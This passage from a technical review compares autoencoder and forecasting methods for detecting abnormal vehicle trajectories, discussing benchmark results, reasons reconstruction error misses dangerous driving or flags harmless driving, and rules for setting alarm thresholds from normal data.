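| Detector | AUPRC (%) | AUROC (%) | False-alarm rate at 95% detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 47.2 | 72.3 | 81.2 |
| Straight line between first and last positions | 50.5 | 73.1 | 82.2 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 59.2 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| Graph autoencoder (neighbours) | 59.7 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
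| LaneGCN autoencoder (neighbours and map) | 57.2 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| LSTM + one-class SVM | 34.5 | 50.5 | 98.3 |
| Graph + one-class SVM | 33.3 | 59.2 | 91.3 |
| LaneGCN + one-class SVM | 51.9 | 72.9 | 82.0 |
| LSTM + DSVDD | 51.4 | 69.3 | 88.8 |
| Graph + DSVDD | 48.1 | 69.7 | 85.4 |
| LaneGCN + DSVDD | 53.1 | 72.3 | 85.6 |

The three reconstruction autoencoders did best on every measure. Adding neighbours to the LSTM autoencoder raised its AUROC by 0.2 points, and the version with neighbours and a map did 1.3 points worse. Wiederer and colleagues report only one figure per method, so gaps this small may be due to chance.

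The lead over constant velocity is larger, at 4.5 points of AUROC, but it rests on only 80 abnormal scenes. Successive time steps in a scene are nearly identical, so the 1,412 abnormal steps provide much less information than the same number of independent steps would. If each scene counted as one observation, a standard formula would put the uncertainty of the best AUROC at about four points either way. The comparison between methods is more reliable than this, because they were all tested on the same scenes. All three autoencoders also beat both simple rules, so the advantage is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

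The best autoencoder's AUPRC of 59.7% should also be compared with that of random scoring, which roughly equals the share of scored steps that are abnormal. About 20% of the labelled steps are abnormal, but the detectors don't score the first 15 steps of a sequence because the window isn't yet full, which removes 2,400 steps. If those are mostly normal, the abnormal share of the scored steps is closer to 30%, and the best autoencoder's AUPRC is about twice that of random scoring. The LSTM with a one-class SVM is consistent with this estimate, since its AUROC is at chance level and its AUPRC is 34.5%.

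The graph autoencoder had to flag 76% of the normal steps to catch 95% of the abnormal ones, and no other detector did meaningfully better. Because abnormal driving is rare in real traffic, nearly all its alarms would be false.

Even that figure doesn't measure false alarms on real cars. A person also drove the target car in the 80 normal test sequences, and a vehicle model turned the key presses into a smooth path. The test therefore included no normal targets with a real tracker's jumps and jitter, although the training data did. The test also excluded the ambiguous steps, which a monitor in a moving car could not skip.

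### Crafted changes to recorded paths

Jiao and colleagues studied a different kind of anomaly. They made small, calculated changes to recorded two-second paths from Argoverse 1 and Argoverse 2 so that software would forecast the car's motion incorrectly. The altered paths look almost the same as the originals to a person. One version of the changes pushes the forecast sideways, and the other makes it wrong in any direction.

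The semantic autoencoder, whose latent representation includes lateral intention and time headway, was trained without any anomalies. Its AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two kinds of change in Argoverse 1, and 0.77 and 0.79 in Argoverse 2. Two other detectors that needed no labels, a one-class SVM on the raw paths and a general method for learning representations of time series, scored between 0.54 and 0.64. A supervised detector trained on labelled examples of the same kind of change reached 0.93 to 0.98.

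Jiao and colleagues also report F1 at the threshold that catches 80% of anomalies, so precision can be calculated. By this calculation, about 55% of the semantic autoencoder's alarms were correct on one part of Argoverse 1 (F1 of 0.65) and about 40% on Argoverse 2 (F1 of 0.53). About 82% of the supervised detector's alarms were correct on the same part of Argoverse 1 (F1 of 0.81). Another of the supervised detector's results, an F1 of 0.99, cannot come from the stated method, because F1 cannot exceed 0.89 when the detection rate is 80%.

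Labels helped less when the test anomalies were of a new kind. In Argoverse 1, when detectors were trained on sideways changes and tested on the other kind of anomaly, the best supervised detector's score fell from 0.93 to 0.89. A supervised classifier on a latent representation without assigned meanings fell from 0.86 to 0.58. The classifier on the semantic latent representation fell from 0.85 to 0.81, the same score as the unsupervised autoencoder, which had not learned from any anomalies. The advantage of having labels therefore depends on how closely future anomalies resemble the labelled ones.

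These results provide little evidence about drunk or distracted drivers. Nobody drove the altered paths, and Jiao and colleagues counted a path as anomalous only if it caused a large enough forecasting error. Driving that is clearly odd but easy to forecast would not have counted.

### Larger tests on motorways

Later papers have mostly moved to larger motorway traffic datasets. *Detecting Socially Abnormal Highway Driving Behaviors via Recurrent Graph Attention Networks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses 180 minutes of simulated normal traffic on five miles of a four-lane highway, which gives 920,311 training windows of 15 seconds, sampled once a second. Slow, speeding, tailgating and stalled cars make up roughly 3% to 5% of the test traffic. The paper tests each anomaly separately as well as all four together, so its results show how much a detector's AUROC depends on the anomaly.

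| Detector | Slow (%) | Speeding (%) | Tailgating (%) | Stalled (%) | All four, per vehicle (%) | All four, per scene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 43.2 | 87.1 | 84.0 | 1.0 | 61.7 | 71.4 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 66.8 | 92.3 | 70.9 | 67.6 | 77.0 | 74.5 |
| Graph autoencoder | 57.3 | 71.2 | 49.1 | 45.4 | 64.1 | 67.8 |
| Hu and colleagues' autoencoder | 84.1 | 99.5 | 74.7 | 76.2 | 90.0 | 84.1 |

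The constant-velocity rule's 1% on stalled cars is far worse than guessing, because a stationary car fits the rule perfectly and almost every normal car scores higher. The rule's 84% on tailgating is misleadingly high. Hu and colleagues explain that the simulator uses a different car-following formula for tailgaters, so their speed varies differently from that of other cars. Real tailgaters may not show this difference.

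Hu and colleagues' own autoencoder outputs a probability distribution instead of a single path, and its anomaly score is high when the actual movement was improbable under that distribution. It treats the lane as a choice among a few options and models position, speed and acceleration separately. When they replaced this output with a single two-dimensional distribution over position in the same network, the per-vehicle AUROC fell from 90.0% to 65.5%. In this comparison, the definition of the error affected AUROC more than the choice between most of the competing networks.

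The detector also works better for searching recordings than one might expect from its average precision of 0.381 (a metric closely related to AUPRC), since 82 of its 100 highest-scoring windows were truly anomalous. The HighD drone recordings of German motorways had no anomaly labels, so Hu and colleagues inspected the top results by eye. The highest-scoring car had cut in front of another while braking hard, and the next was driving about 20 mph faster than usual for the slow lane.

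Han, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle trajectory anomaly detection based on multi-level spatio-temporal interaction dependency*, compared old and new detectors on HighD and on TrackRisk, a dataset of 12 hours of motorway and tunnel traffic. Their new graph-based network reached an AUROC of 91.3% on TrackRisk and 82.7% on HighD, and the diffusion model DiffTAD reached 90.2% and 80.3%. The LSTM autoencoder reached 76.5% and 62.7%, and the constant-velocity rule 60.7% and 53.3%. The newer methods therefore perform much better than plain reconstruction error, but the best of them had an average precision of only 0.348 on TrackRisk, so it would still raise many false alarms.

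The TrackRisk figures for the older detectors should be read with some caution. For the four detectors that both papers tested, every per-vehicle AUROC is within 1.5 points of what Hu and colleagues found on simulated traffic, even when broken down by type of anomaly. Such close agreement on different roads is surprising, so it would be unwise to count the two papers as independent evidence about those detectors.

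### Why the ranking changed between 2021 and 2022

On MAAD, a latent score beat the constant-velocity model, which beat the best reconstruction autoencoder. On R-U-MAAD, reconstruction autoencoders ranked first and the latent scores mostly ranked last. The datasets differ in too many ways for these results alone to show why the rankings changed, so the explanations below are inferences.

The amount of training data may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. R-U-MAAD has about 33 times as many training windows as MAAD, which doesn't help constant velocity because that model isn't trained. The recurrent autoencoder's AUROC was 56.2% on MAAD, while its counterpart on R-U-MAAD reached 76.6%. With Hu and colleagues' 920,311 windows it was 77.0%, well ahead of constant velocity. However, the lane-aware forecasting network of Chakraborty and colleagues reached 87.2% with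 MAAD's 80 scenes, while the graph autoencoder reached only 64.1% with Hu and colleagues' far larger set.

The kind of driving probably matters as much. On a straight motorway, normal cars mostly hold their speed and direction, so a constant-velocity rule fits them well and fits a skidding car badly. City drivers turn and brake at every junction, so the rule's error is large even for ordinary driving. Wiederer and colleagues add that simple linear rules work only for anomalies with strong acceleration or sharp turns. Many of the anomalies in R-U-MAAD have neither. Wrong-way driving is the most common type, with 202 of the 1,412 abnormal steps, and 54% of the abnormal steps belong to types that are abnormal in relation to the map. This explanation has the most direct support, because when Hu and colleagues changed only the anomaly and kept the detectors and training data fixed, the constant-velocity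 rule's result fell from 87% to 1%.

The detectors also had different tasks on the two benchmarks. On MAAD, they must judge whether anything in the scene is abnormal, and the other driver can react, so one person's mistake may show in two paths. On R-U-MAAD, they judge one particular car while the rest replay their recorded movements. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the LSTM autoencoder led constant velocity by 15 points when they scored individual vehicles but by only 3 when they scored whole scenes. A similar effect could explain part of the rule's strong results on MAAD.

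The fall of the latent scores may be the least meaningful change, because the two benchmarks tested different ones. Kernel density estimation won on MAAD but isn't among the 11 detectors on R-U-MAAD. The latent scores there came from one-class SVMs and DSVDD, and their failure doesn't show that kernel density estimation would have failed too. Computing time is a likely obstacle to using it. Hu and colleagues gave up on kernel density estimation when it had not finished after two days.

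Later work still models normal driving directly but uses fewer computing resources. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, describe the encoder's features with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of a limited number of bell-shaped distributions, which needs no stored training data. On Shifts, a dataset for testing forecasts in unfamiliar conditions, the combined system improved detection of such conditions by 2.8% over earlier methods. The method in *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also learns only the distribution of expert driving, on the grounds that autoencoders often reconstruct simple anomalies too well to flag them.

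## Why does the error miss some dangerous driving and flag harmless driving?

Reconstruction error measures how hard a path is for the autoencoder to rebuild, which doesn't always match how dangerous the path is. A wrong-way driver at a steady speed can score near zero, while a careful driver making a three-point turn can set off the alarm. These mismatches come partly from how autoencoders generalise and partly from what engineers leave out of the input. Even a perfect detector of unusual driving would miss dangerous habits that many drivers share.

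### Paths unlike the training data

Training lowers the error on normal windows but does not keep it high on others. A linear autoencoder, which has no nonlinear layers, can therefore have low error even on windows far from normal.

A car driving at a steady speed v has forward positions v × (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2) at five moments half a second apart, measured from the first. If the training data contains only cars driving steadily at 8 to 14 m/s, a linear autoencoder with one latent number can reconstruct all of them perfectly, because the encoder finds the best-fitting v and the decoder multiplies (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2) by it. A car driving at a steady 40 m/s (144 km/h) on the same street has positions 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 metres. The encoder outputs 40, the decoder returns the same five positions, and the score is 0. A car reversing at a steady 10 m/s also scores 0, while the braking car from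 the earlier worked example scores 2.1.

Bouman and Heskes prove the general case. Write a window as a row of numbers x, with the training average already subtracted, and let the d columns of V be the perpendicular directions in which the training data varies most. The best linear autoencoder rebuilds x as xVVᵀ, the nearest point on the flat surface that those directions span. Any point on that surface has the form a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers, and

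aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The error is zero however large c is, so some windows arbitrarily far from the training data score no higher than any normal one.

Nonlinear layers only partly help. The most common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Far enough outside the training data, moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network can behave like a linear one there. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU network on 100 points from a single cluster and found a region well outside the cluster where the error was lower than in much of the cluster itself. Sigmoid units, which flatten out at extreme inputs, avoided this, but with two clusters they left a band of low error between the clusters.

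In traffic, the space between clusters of normal driving may matter more than the space far from them, because a path that mixes several normal kinds of movement can be abnormal. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, call the failure to detect such mixtures "join blindness". A linear autoencoder can't avoid it, because if it reconstructs some windows perfectly, it must also reconstruct every sum and difference of them. For example, adding firm braking to a lane change at steady speed and subtracting steady driving gives a lane change under firm braking. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs the three ordinary movements perfectly therefore gives the combination a score of zero.

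The failure also occurs in larger networks. Bouman and Heskes trained an image autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then decoded a point in its latent space to make an image that resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-rebuilt training image. Whether such low-error regions appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes changed from one pass over the data to the next. An engineer without labelled anomalies therefore can't tell from the training results whether a particular network has this problem. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for low-error outputs that look nothing like the training data. This should suit trajectories, because a person can usually tell quickly whether a car would drive a decoded path.

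These experiments used images and synthetic points, and the evidence from driving is milder. In Hu and colleagues' simulated motorway traffic, the LSTM autoencoder detected speeding cars well, so it did not extrapolate the way the linear example does, possibly because the outputs of some LSTM units level off. It did much worse on stalled cars. A stationary path is about as simple as a path can be, and Yamaç and colleagues found that anomalies simpler than the normal data can even reverse the scores, so that the anomalies get lower errors. One of their image networks reconstructed strongly blurred photographs with about a ninth of the error it made on sharp ones, and its AUROC for detecting blur averaged 0.13, where guessing would give 0.5. *OOD-RL-Bench* accordingly warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

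### Context missing from the input

In agent-centred coordinates, a driver going the wrong way at a steady 50 km/h produces the same input as one going the right way. Both therefore get the same reconstruction error, and neither a larger network nor more data can separate them.

The 2021 motorway tests by Wiederer and colleagues fit this explanation, although their networks used displacements without the rotation. Detectors that scored reconstruction error had AUROCs between 54% and 69% on wrong-way driving. The best reconstruction autoencoder reached 99% on cars leaving the road but 61% on wrong-way drivers. The recurrent autoencoder had an AUROC of 36% on tailgating, so it usually scored tailgaters lower than normal drivers. These figures are rough because each type of anomaly had only three recordings.

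A detector can miss collisions in the same way. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two cars that touch side to side at low speed. Each car's motion is smooth and easy to forecast, so a detector that checks one agent at a time raises no alarm. The paper's system adds a detector for the relative motion of pairs of road users and combines its score with the scores of two others, one for individual paths and one for the whole camera image.

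Chakraborty and colleagues solved the wrong-way problem for their forecasting networks on the same simulated motorway by adding the road to the input. When a car crossed the divider, the networks kept forecasting movement in the lane's legal direction, so the prediction error jumped. In the 2022 city benchmark of Wiederer and colleagues, giving an autoencoder a map did not improve its results, perhaps because only a forecaster needs the lane, to predict where the car will go next. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this is the reason.

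Information about neighbouring cars can make a model perform worse. Chakraborty and colleagues' recurrent forecaster got much worse when they added the positions of nearby cars, and they suggest that the network was too simple or the cut-off distance for "nearby" was badly chosen. Wiederer and colleagues added one or two normally driven cars to 22 of their motorway scenes, without retraining. The reconstruction detector's AUROC was 69% with two cars, 78% with three and 52% with four. Latent density was much steadier, falling from 92% to 89%.

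Some missing context can be computed instead of learned. A car can calculate the gap to the vehicle ahead from the tracks, and a fixed rule on that gap is a more dependable tailgating alarm than a network that has to learn that the gap matters.

### Harmless driving that is hard to rebuild

An autoencoder with a small latent representation uses it to encode the movements that reduce the training error most, which are the common ones. Yamaç and colleagues describe the danger as keeping what all kinds of normal data share and losing what is specific to each. The autoencoder may then reconstruct a lawful U-turn as something closer to an ordinary turn, with a large error.

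Widening the latent representation can improve detection. In the handwriting test, where the normal data is again 4s, 5s and 7s, Yamaç and colleagues raised the latent size from 2 to 9, and the AUROC rose from 0.866 to 0.893. The earlier particle-physics result showed the opposite, and without labelled anomalies it is hard to know whether the latent size is too small or too large.

Harmless driving can also score high just because it is rare. In one motorway test scene that annotators labelled normal, a car weaved slightly and the latent-density score of Wiederer and colleagues' 2021 detector rose. The researchers attributed the rise to the small number of such movements in the training data.

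Tracking noise also adds to the error, because it has no pattern that a compressor could use to rebuild it. If each of n input coordinates carries independent noise with variance σ², a linear autoencoder with d latent numbers leaves about (n − d)σ² of it in the total squared error. For a window of 16 positions and 8 latent numbers, that adds 24σ²/16 = 1.5σ² to the score. If we simplify by applying Yao and colleagues' noise estimates to both coordinates, the same driving picks up 0.025 square metres of noise error when the car is 10 metres away and 0.094, almost four times as much, when it is 40 metres away. Both amounts are far below the swerving car's 0.71, but a threshold set just above ordinary nearby traffic could fall between them, and distant cars would then trigger alarms because of tracking noise alone.

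### Anomalies in the training data

Recorded traffic contains some bad driving, and squared error gives it disproportionate influence on training. If 1% of training windows are anomalies whose squared errors are 50 times the normal size, they account for 0.5/(0.5 + 0.99), or about a third, of the total training error. The network can greatly reduce that total by learning to reconstruct them. Similar anomalies on the road then score low as well.

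The same arithmetic applies to a lawful but rare manoeuvre. If a U-turn makes up one window in 10,000 and its error is also 50 times normal, it contributes about 0.5% of the total error, so learning it would reduce that total very little. The training error doesn't distinguish a U-turn from a drunken swerve, so the network learns the manoeuvres that are common and simple enough, and the detector flags the rest.

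*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tested how anomalies in the training data affect detectors, using shares of up to 10%. Random contamination sharply harmed an LSTM autoencoder at every level tested, while a plain autoencoder got worse more gradually. Simpler methods such as principal component analysis changed much less. The detectors' ranking on clean data poorly predicted their ranking on contaminated data. This is a concern for traffic because LSTM autoencoders are a standard choice and nobody knows how many anomalies the recordings contain. However, an industrial plant differs a lot from a road, and the size of the effect on trajectories is unknown.

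Some methods for handling contamination require the share of anomalous data as an input. Masakuna and colleagues designed their cleaning step to work without that figure, which is an advantage for recorded traffic, but the earlier concern about U-turns still applies.

### How far the remedies work

Most remedies try to make the network rebuild only normal data. A memory module stores a set of typical latent vectors and replaces each new one with a mixture of them, so the decoder receives only combinations of normal patterns. Bouman and Heskes accept that this can limit how well the network rebuilds distant anomalies, but they say it severely reduces the network's ability to rebuild anything, which would mean more false alarms. In the scores that Yamaç and colleagues list for older methods, a memory autoencoder also had a slightly lower F1 on a set of heart-patient records (51%) than an isolation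 forest (53%), a simple method that scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the rest.

Scoring the latent representation is another option, but Bouman and Heskes note that anomalies may share a latent region with normal data. One such method, DSVDD, came last of twelve older methods on the heart records but fourth of eleven on a set of small photographs. Results on the two driving benchmarks of Wiederer and colleagues were just as mixed.

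Using both the image error and the latent error makes more sense than choosing between them. In the handwriting test, Yamaç and colleagues found that the digit 8 had a large image error and a small latent error, while the digit 1 had the opposite. They obtained the latent error by training a second autoencoder on the latent vectors of the first.

They also changed the training itself. They disturb a normal example s to get s̃, run it through the network to get ŝ, and minimise

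d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃)),

where d is a distance and α sets how strong the separation must be. The first term pulls the output towards the clean example, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed copy. Used alone, this raised the handwriting AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. With the second autoencoder and a penalty that keeps most latent units inactive, it reached 0.928. For photographs spoiled by noise, blur, rain or murky water, the average AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.93, although the training disturbances had included noise and blur.

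Yamaç and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds only near the disturbances used in training, so anyone applying the method to traffic would have to decide in advance what bad driving looks like. That choice also affects false alarms. If the disturbances are small random shifts in position, the network learns to treat tracking noise as abnormal. Roy and Bilodeau trained on jittered copies for the opposite reason, so that the network would treat such noise as normal.

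*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) argues that training should learn the distribution of normal data, not just minimise the error. A normalised autoencoder uses the error E(x) to define a probability density proportional to exp(−E(x)). Because total probability must equal one, a low error in a region without data takes probability away from the normal data, so training raises the error there. This addresses the cause of over-generalisation more directly than a memory module does, but it would not help detect a wrong-way driver whose input is identical to a lawful driver's.

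For driving, the best-supported remedy is still forecasting with lane information, and that support comes mostly from two cars on a straight simulated motorway.

### Unusual driving and dangerous driving

Even if all of these problems were solved and the score measured rarity exactly, rarity and danger would still be different things.

Lyu and colleagues compared a forecaster's errors with five physical measures of risk over 28,982 highway scenes. The forecaster was a Transformer, a neural network built on attention. The strongest rank correlation was 0.312, for harsh closing on another vehicle, which means that one ranking accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. For the smallest gap to another vehicle, the correlation was −0.162. Lyu and colleagues say they would expect a moderate correlation, because the risk measures mostly compare two vehicles at a time and cannot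 represent danger that involves several. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given for a weak correlation from a detector that found nothing dangerous at all. Only an independent record of which scenes were dangerous could settle the question, and they had none.

They then flagged scenes with an isolation forest and compared the result with two baselines. The first was a rule that flags any scene in which the time to collision (the time until two vehicles would hit each other at their current speeds) falls below 1.5 seconds. The second was an isolation forest that used four physical quantities, including time to collision and maximum acceleration. Of the 2,832 scenes that the Transformer method flagged, both baselines also flagged 1,713, the second baseline alone flagged 512, the rule alone flagged 219, and neither flagged 388.

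Lyu and colleagues present the 388 as risks that simpler methods overlook. In the one they show, the lead vehicle drifts sideways and the one behind brakes abruptly, though the time to collision never falls below the limit. That scene does look worth finding. Nobody confirmed that the others were dangerous, and some may be tracking errors. The filter removed only jumps of more than 10 metres between frames, so a 5-metre jump would have stayed in the data, even though it implies a speed of 180 km/h. A score based on the largest error would flag it.

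The counts also depend on the share of scenes flagged. Lyu and colleagues set it at 15% for this comparison, and a different share would have changed the 388. The comparison also seems to cover only part of the 28,982 scenes, since 2,832 is 15% of about 18,900.

The Transformer method did not flag 1,575 (45%) of the 3,507 scenes that the time-to-collision rule flagged. Many of these were probably ordinary dense traffic in which the drivers behind were already slowing down, and a forecaster that handles such traffic well should not flag them. But a few may have been near misses, which a safety monitor is meant to catch, so it would be unwise to replace the rule with the learned score.

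Flagged scenes looked riskier on average. Their shortest time to collision averaged 1.48 seconds, compared with 2.56 seconds for the others, and their maximum acceleration was 4.85 m/s², compared with 2.93 m/s². The flagging method itself causes part of the difference in acceleration, because sudden changes of speed are hard to forecast and so produce the errors that get a scene flagged.

Another approach is to include danger in the training. Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that unsupervised methods cannot tell safety-critical deviations from benign outliers. They simulated drives of varying quality, trained a network to give better drives a higher reward, and then fine-tuned it on labels marking the hazardous events that ended the worst drives. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 in a study with more than 14,000 simulated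 trajectories. However, the test labels came from hand-written rules about driving style, and the limit for sudden turns came from a study of when people report discomfort. Although the network learned from simulated hazards, the AUROC measures its agreement with these rules, which are again only a stand-in for danger.

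## How is a threshold set from normal driving alone?

Engineers run the trained autoencoder on recorded normal driving, collect the reconstruction errors e₁, …, eₙ, and choose a threshold τ that few of them exceed. The common rules for choosing τ differ mainly in how they estimate the false-alarm rate from these n errors. These rules use no anomalies, so they don't control the miss rate.

*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) describes the usual method when labelled anomalies are available, which is to score labelled validation data and keep the threshold that does best on a chosen measure. Labels are usually too scarce for that, but they can still affect the detector when the formula for τ uses only normal errors. Roy and Bilodeau, for example, computed τ without anomalies but trained their network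 several times and kept the version that best separated normal paths from made-up abnormal ones.

### The mean plus a few standard deviations

The simplest rule is

τ = μ + kσ,

where μ is the mean of the normal errors, σ their standard deviation and k a multiplier that the engineer picks. If the errors followed a bell curve, k would fix the false-alarm rate at 0.62% for k = 2.5, 0.13% for k = 3 and about three in ten million for k = 5.

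Reconstruction errors seldom follow a bell curve. A squared error cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, and most windows are easy to reconstruct while a few are hard, so the distribution has a long tail of high errors. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) applies the rule with k = 5 to the reported movements of fishing vessels. A single threshold for all vessels flagged 234 of 108,220 test windows (0.22%), whereas a bell curve predicts 0.03 windows. The bell curve predicts poorly this far into the tail, although some of the 234 may be real anomalies, since the recordings had no labels.

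Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, used k = 2.5 on simulated jet-engine sensors. In the simplest of four data sets, they flagged 3.4% of healthy windows, over five times the 0.62% expected from a bell curve. Faulty windows made up about 1% of the total, so precision was between 20% and 37% across the four sets. The bell-curve assumption may not explain the whole gap in false alarms, because they counted an engine as healthy until the last tenth of its life, and some engines may have started to wear out earlier.

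Whatever the distribution of the errors, at most 1/(1 + k²) of them can lie above μ + kσ (Cantelli's inequality). This limit is 10% for k = 3 and 3.8% for k = 5. If the distribution is unknown, a "three sigma" threshold could therefore flag anywhere from none to 10% of the windows used to set it.

The choice of k varies widely. *MLE-UVAD* (2026), a detector for surveillance video, scores each frame by its similarity to the rebuilt frame and flags those more than half a standard deviation below the mean (k = 0.5). If the scores were normally distributed, this would flag 31% of frames. The detector calculates the mean and standard deviation from the footage it is searching, including any anomalies, which may be reasonable for a clip known to contain an incident but would not work in ordinary traffic.

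Outliers in the calibration set are another problem, because μ and σ are both sensitive to them. Suppose 1,000 normal errors have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so that k = 3 gives a threshold of 0.07. One tracking glitch with an error of 2 raises the standard deviation to about 0.063 and the threshold to 0.23. The detector will then miss every anomaly with an error between 0.07 and 0.23. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) describes a filter that removes outlying training samples using the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median), which a single extreme value barely changes. The filter is meant to protect the network's training, but it would also protect a threshold.

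### Roy and Bilodeau's stricter version

The earliest of the trajectory autoencoders described so far uses a variant of this rule. Roy and Bilodeau set

τ = mean(S_tr) + mean(S_va) + 3 × (SD(S_tr) + SD(S_va)),

where S_tr and S_va are the errors on the training and validation windows and SD is the standard deviation.

The formula adds the training and validation terms instead of averaging them, so it is not a three-sigma rule despite the "3". If both sets of errors have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then τ = 2μ + 6σ, which is double the three-sigma threshold. This equals μ + kσ with k = 6 + μ/σ, so k is 10 if the mean error is four times the standard deviation.

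They tested a separate detector at each of four intersections. They made anomalies by altering real paths while keeping the fluctuation in position and speed similar. Their examples of abnormal behaviour include a car following a route normally used by pedestrians.

| Site | Road users | Normal samples | Made-up anomalies | Anomalies caught (%) | Normal samples flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
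| Sherbrooke | 20 | 20,606 | 406 | 80 | 1 |
| Rouen | 16 | 11,884 | 234 | 85 | 0 |
| St-Marc | 28 | 40,139 | 789 | 32 | 1 |
| René-Lévesque | 31 | 45,341 | 891 | 39 | 1 |

An autoencoder with a single hidden layer detected between 1% and 4% of anomalies at the same sites. A one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest detected between 9% and 21%, but flagged about 10% of normal samples at every site, which suggests that both were preset to flag 10% of samples. The deep autoencoder detected more anomalies than either and raised fewer false alarms. A lower threshold might well have detected more anomalies at the last two sites, with more false alarms, but the results cover only one threshold per site.

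The false-alarm figures need more caution than the detection figures. Roy and Bilodeau describe a training set and a validation set but no separate test set of normal paths. At every site, normal samples outnumber the made-up anomalies by about 51 to one, and Roy and Bilodeau made 50 jittered copies of each original path. This suggests that the normal test samples are the originals plus all their copies, and so the same windows that trained the network and set the threshold. Even the validation windows were not really new, because a random split puts copies of the same path in both the training and validation sets. The 1% is therefore probably the share of familiar windows that the detector flags. The next cyclist at the Rouen intersection, where the data contain one bicycle, could be much more likely to trigger a false alarm.

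The 1% is also suspiciously high for such a strict rule. If training and validation errors were alike, about one normal sample in a hundred had an error more than six standard deviations above the mean, which is not far below the 2.7% maximum that Cantelli's inequality allows. The network probably reconstructed a few road users badly and everyone else well. If so, the same few people and vehicles would trigger the false alarms each time.

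### A percentile of the normal errors

An engineer can set the threshold τ without assuming a shape for the error distribution by choosing the value that a chosen share ε of the errors exceeds. With ε = 1%, τ is the 99th percentile. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025), which covers attacks on the data networks that connect vehicles, compares settings from the 90th to the 100th percentile and uses the 99th percentile of the errors on harmless network traffic from the training data.

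The rule doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve, but the calibration windows must resemble the windows the detector will run on. Training windows are a poor choice because the network was trained to reconstruct them. Their errors tend to be smaller than those of new normal windows, so a threshold at their 99th percentile will flag more than 1% of the new ones. A calibration set of whole drives held out from training avoids this problem. If windows are split at random instead, the training set will contain near-copies of calibration windows, because 16-position windows that start one step apart share 15 positions.

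The rule also needs a lot of data. If the calibration set has 1,000 independent windows, only ten lie above the 99th percentile, and by the standard formula the threshold's true false-alarm rate is likely to be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The same 1,000 windows are too few for a target of one in 10,000, because the largest error among them corresponds to a rate of about one in 1,000. For a target of one in 100,000, the engineer needs a million independent windows to have ten errors above the threshold. At 1.6 seconds each, that is 444 hours of tracked movement. A busy street supplies many agents at once, but cars in the same queue brake together, so their windows are not independent. Conformal methods adjust the percentile to allow for a small calibration set.

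In *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring*, Sabzehi and Rollins (2024) trained autoencoders on motor currents, accelerations and suspension angles from the Curiosity rover's straight drives on Mars, which gave 521,673 four-second samples over 3,815 Martian days. They set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the training errors, mainly to limit the number of samples people would have to examine.

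On the next 850 metres of driving, the engineers' first model flagged six samples. Five were from the rover dropping off a rock, and the sixth was a false alarm. The engineers don't consider drops from small rocks a risk to the rover, but they were glad to know about them because people reviewing a drive often overlook them. The percentile kept the number of samples to review small, but it can't be used to tell whether a flagged event matters or how many faults went unflagged.

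Tukey's rule also uses percentiles, but only the quartiles:

τ = Q₃ + 3 × (Q₃ − Q₁),

where a quarter of the errors lie below Q₁ and a quarter above Q₃. A few extreme errors in the calibration set barely change the quartiles, so the tracking glitch in the earlier example would have almost no effect. The weakness is that the middle half of the errors says little about the tail. Davis, Raina and Jagannathan (2019), in *LSTM-Based Anomaly Detection*, tried the rule on the prediction errors of recurrent networks that forecast traffic speeds, taxi demand and other series. It caught most anomalies but with many false alarms, and on one machine-temperature series only 0.2% of its alarms were right.

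### An assumed share of anomalies

If an engineer believes that a fraction f of the data is anomalous, the detector can flag the fraction f with the highest scores. Boggia and colleagues list this as an option for anyone who roughly knows f. *Unsupervised Consensus-Based Anomaly Detection for Spatiotemporal Malaria Incidence in Ghana* (2026) flags every observation with an error above the 90th percentile. Lyu and colleagues likewise flagged a fixed share of their motorway scenes.

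The threshold is calculated the same way from mixed data as from normal driving alone, but the chosen percentage means something different. With clean calibration data, ε is the false-alarm rate, whereas with mixed data, f is the total alarm rate, however many crashes the recordings contain. If the true share of anomalies is b, precision cannot exceed b/f, even when the detector ranks every anomaly first. For example, flagging 10% of windows when 0.1% are anomalous gives a precision of at most 1%.

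There is no sensible default for f either. In the ten public data sets that Boggia and colleagues used, the share of anomalies ranges from 0.13% of card transactions to 12.9% of readings in one water-quality series. For road traffic nobody knows the figure, and it depends on the definition of an anomaly. The rule suits a search through recordings, where f can be set by how many windows people have time to watch. It makes little sense for a moving car, which would have to flag the same share of windows even on a quiet road.

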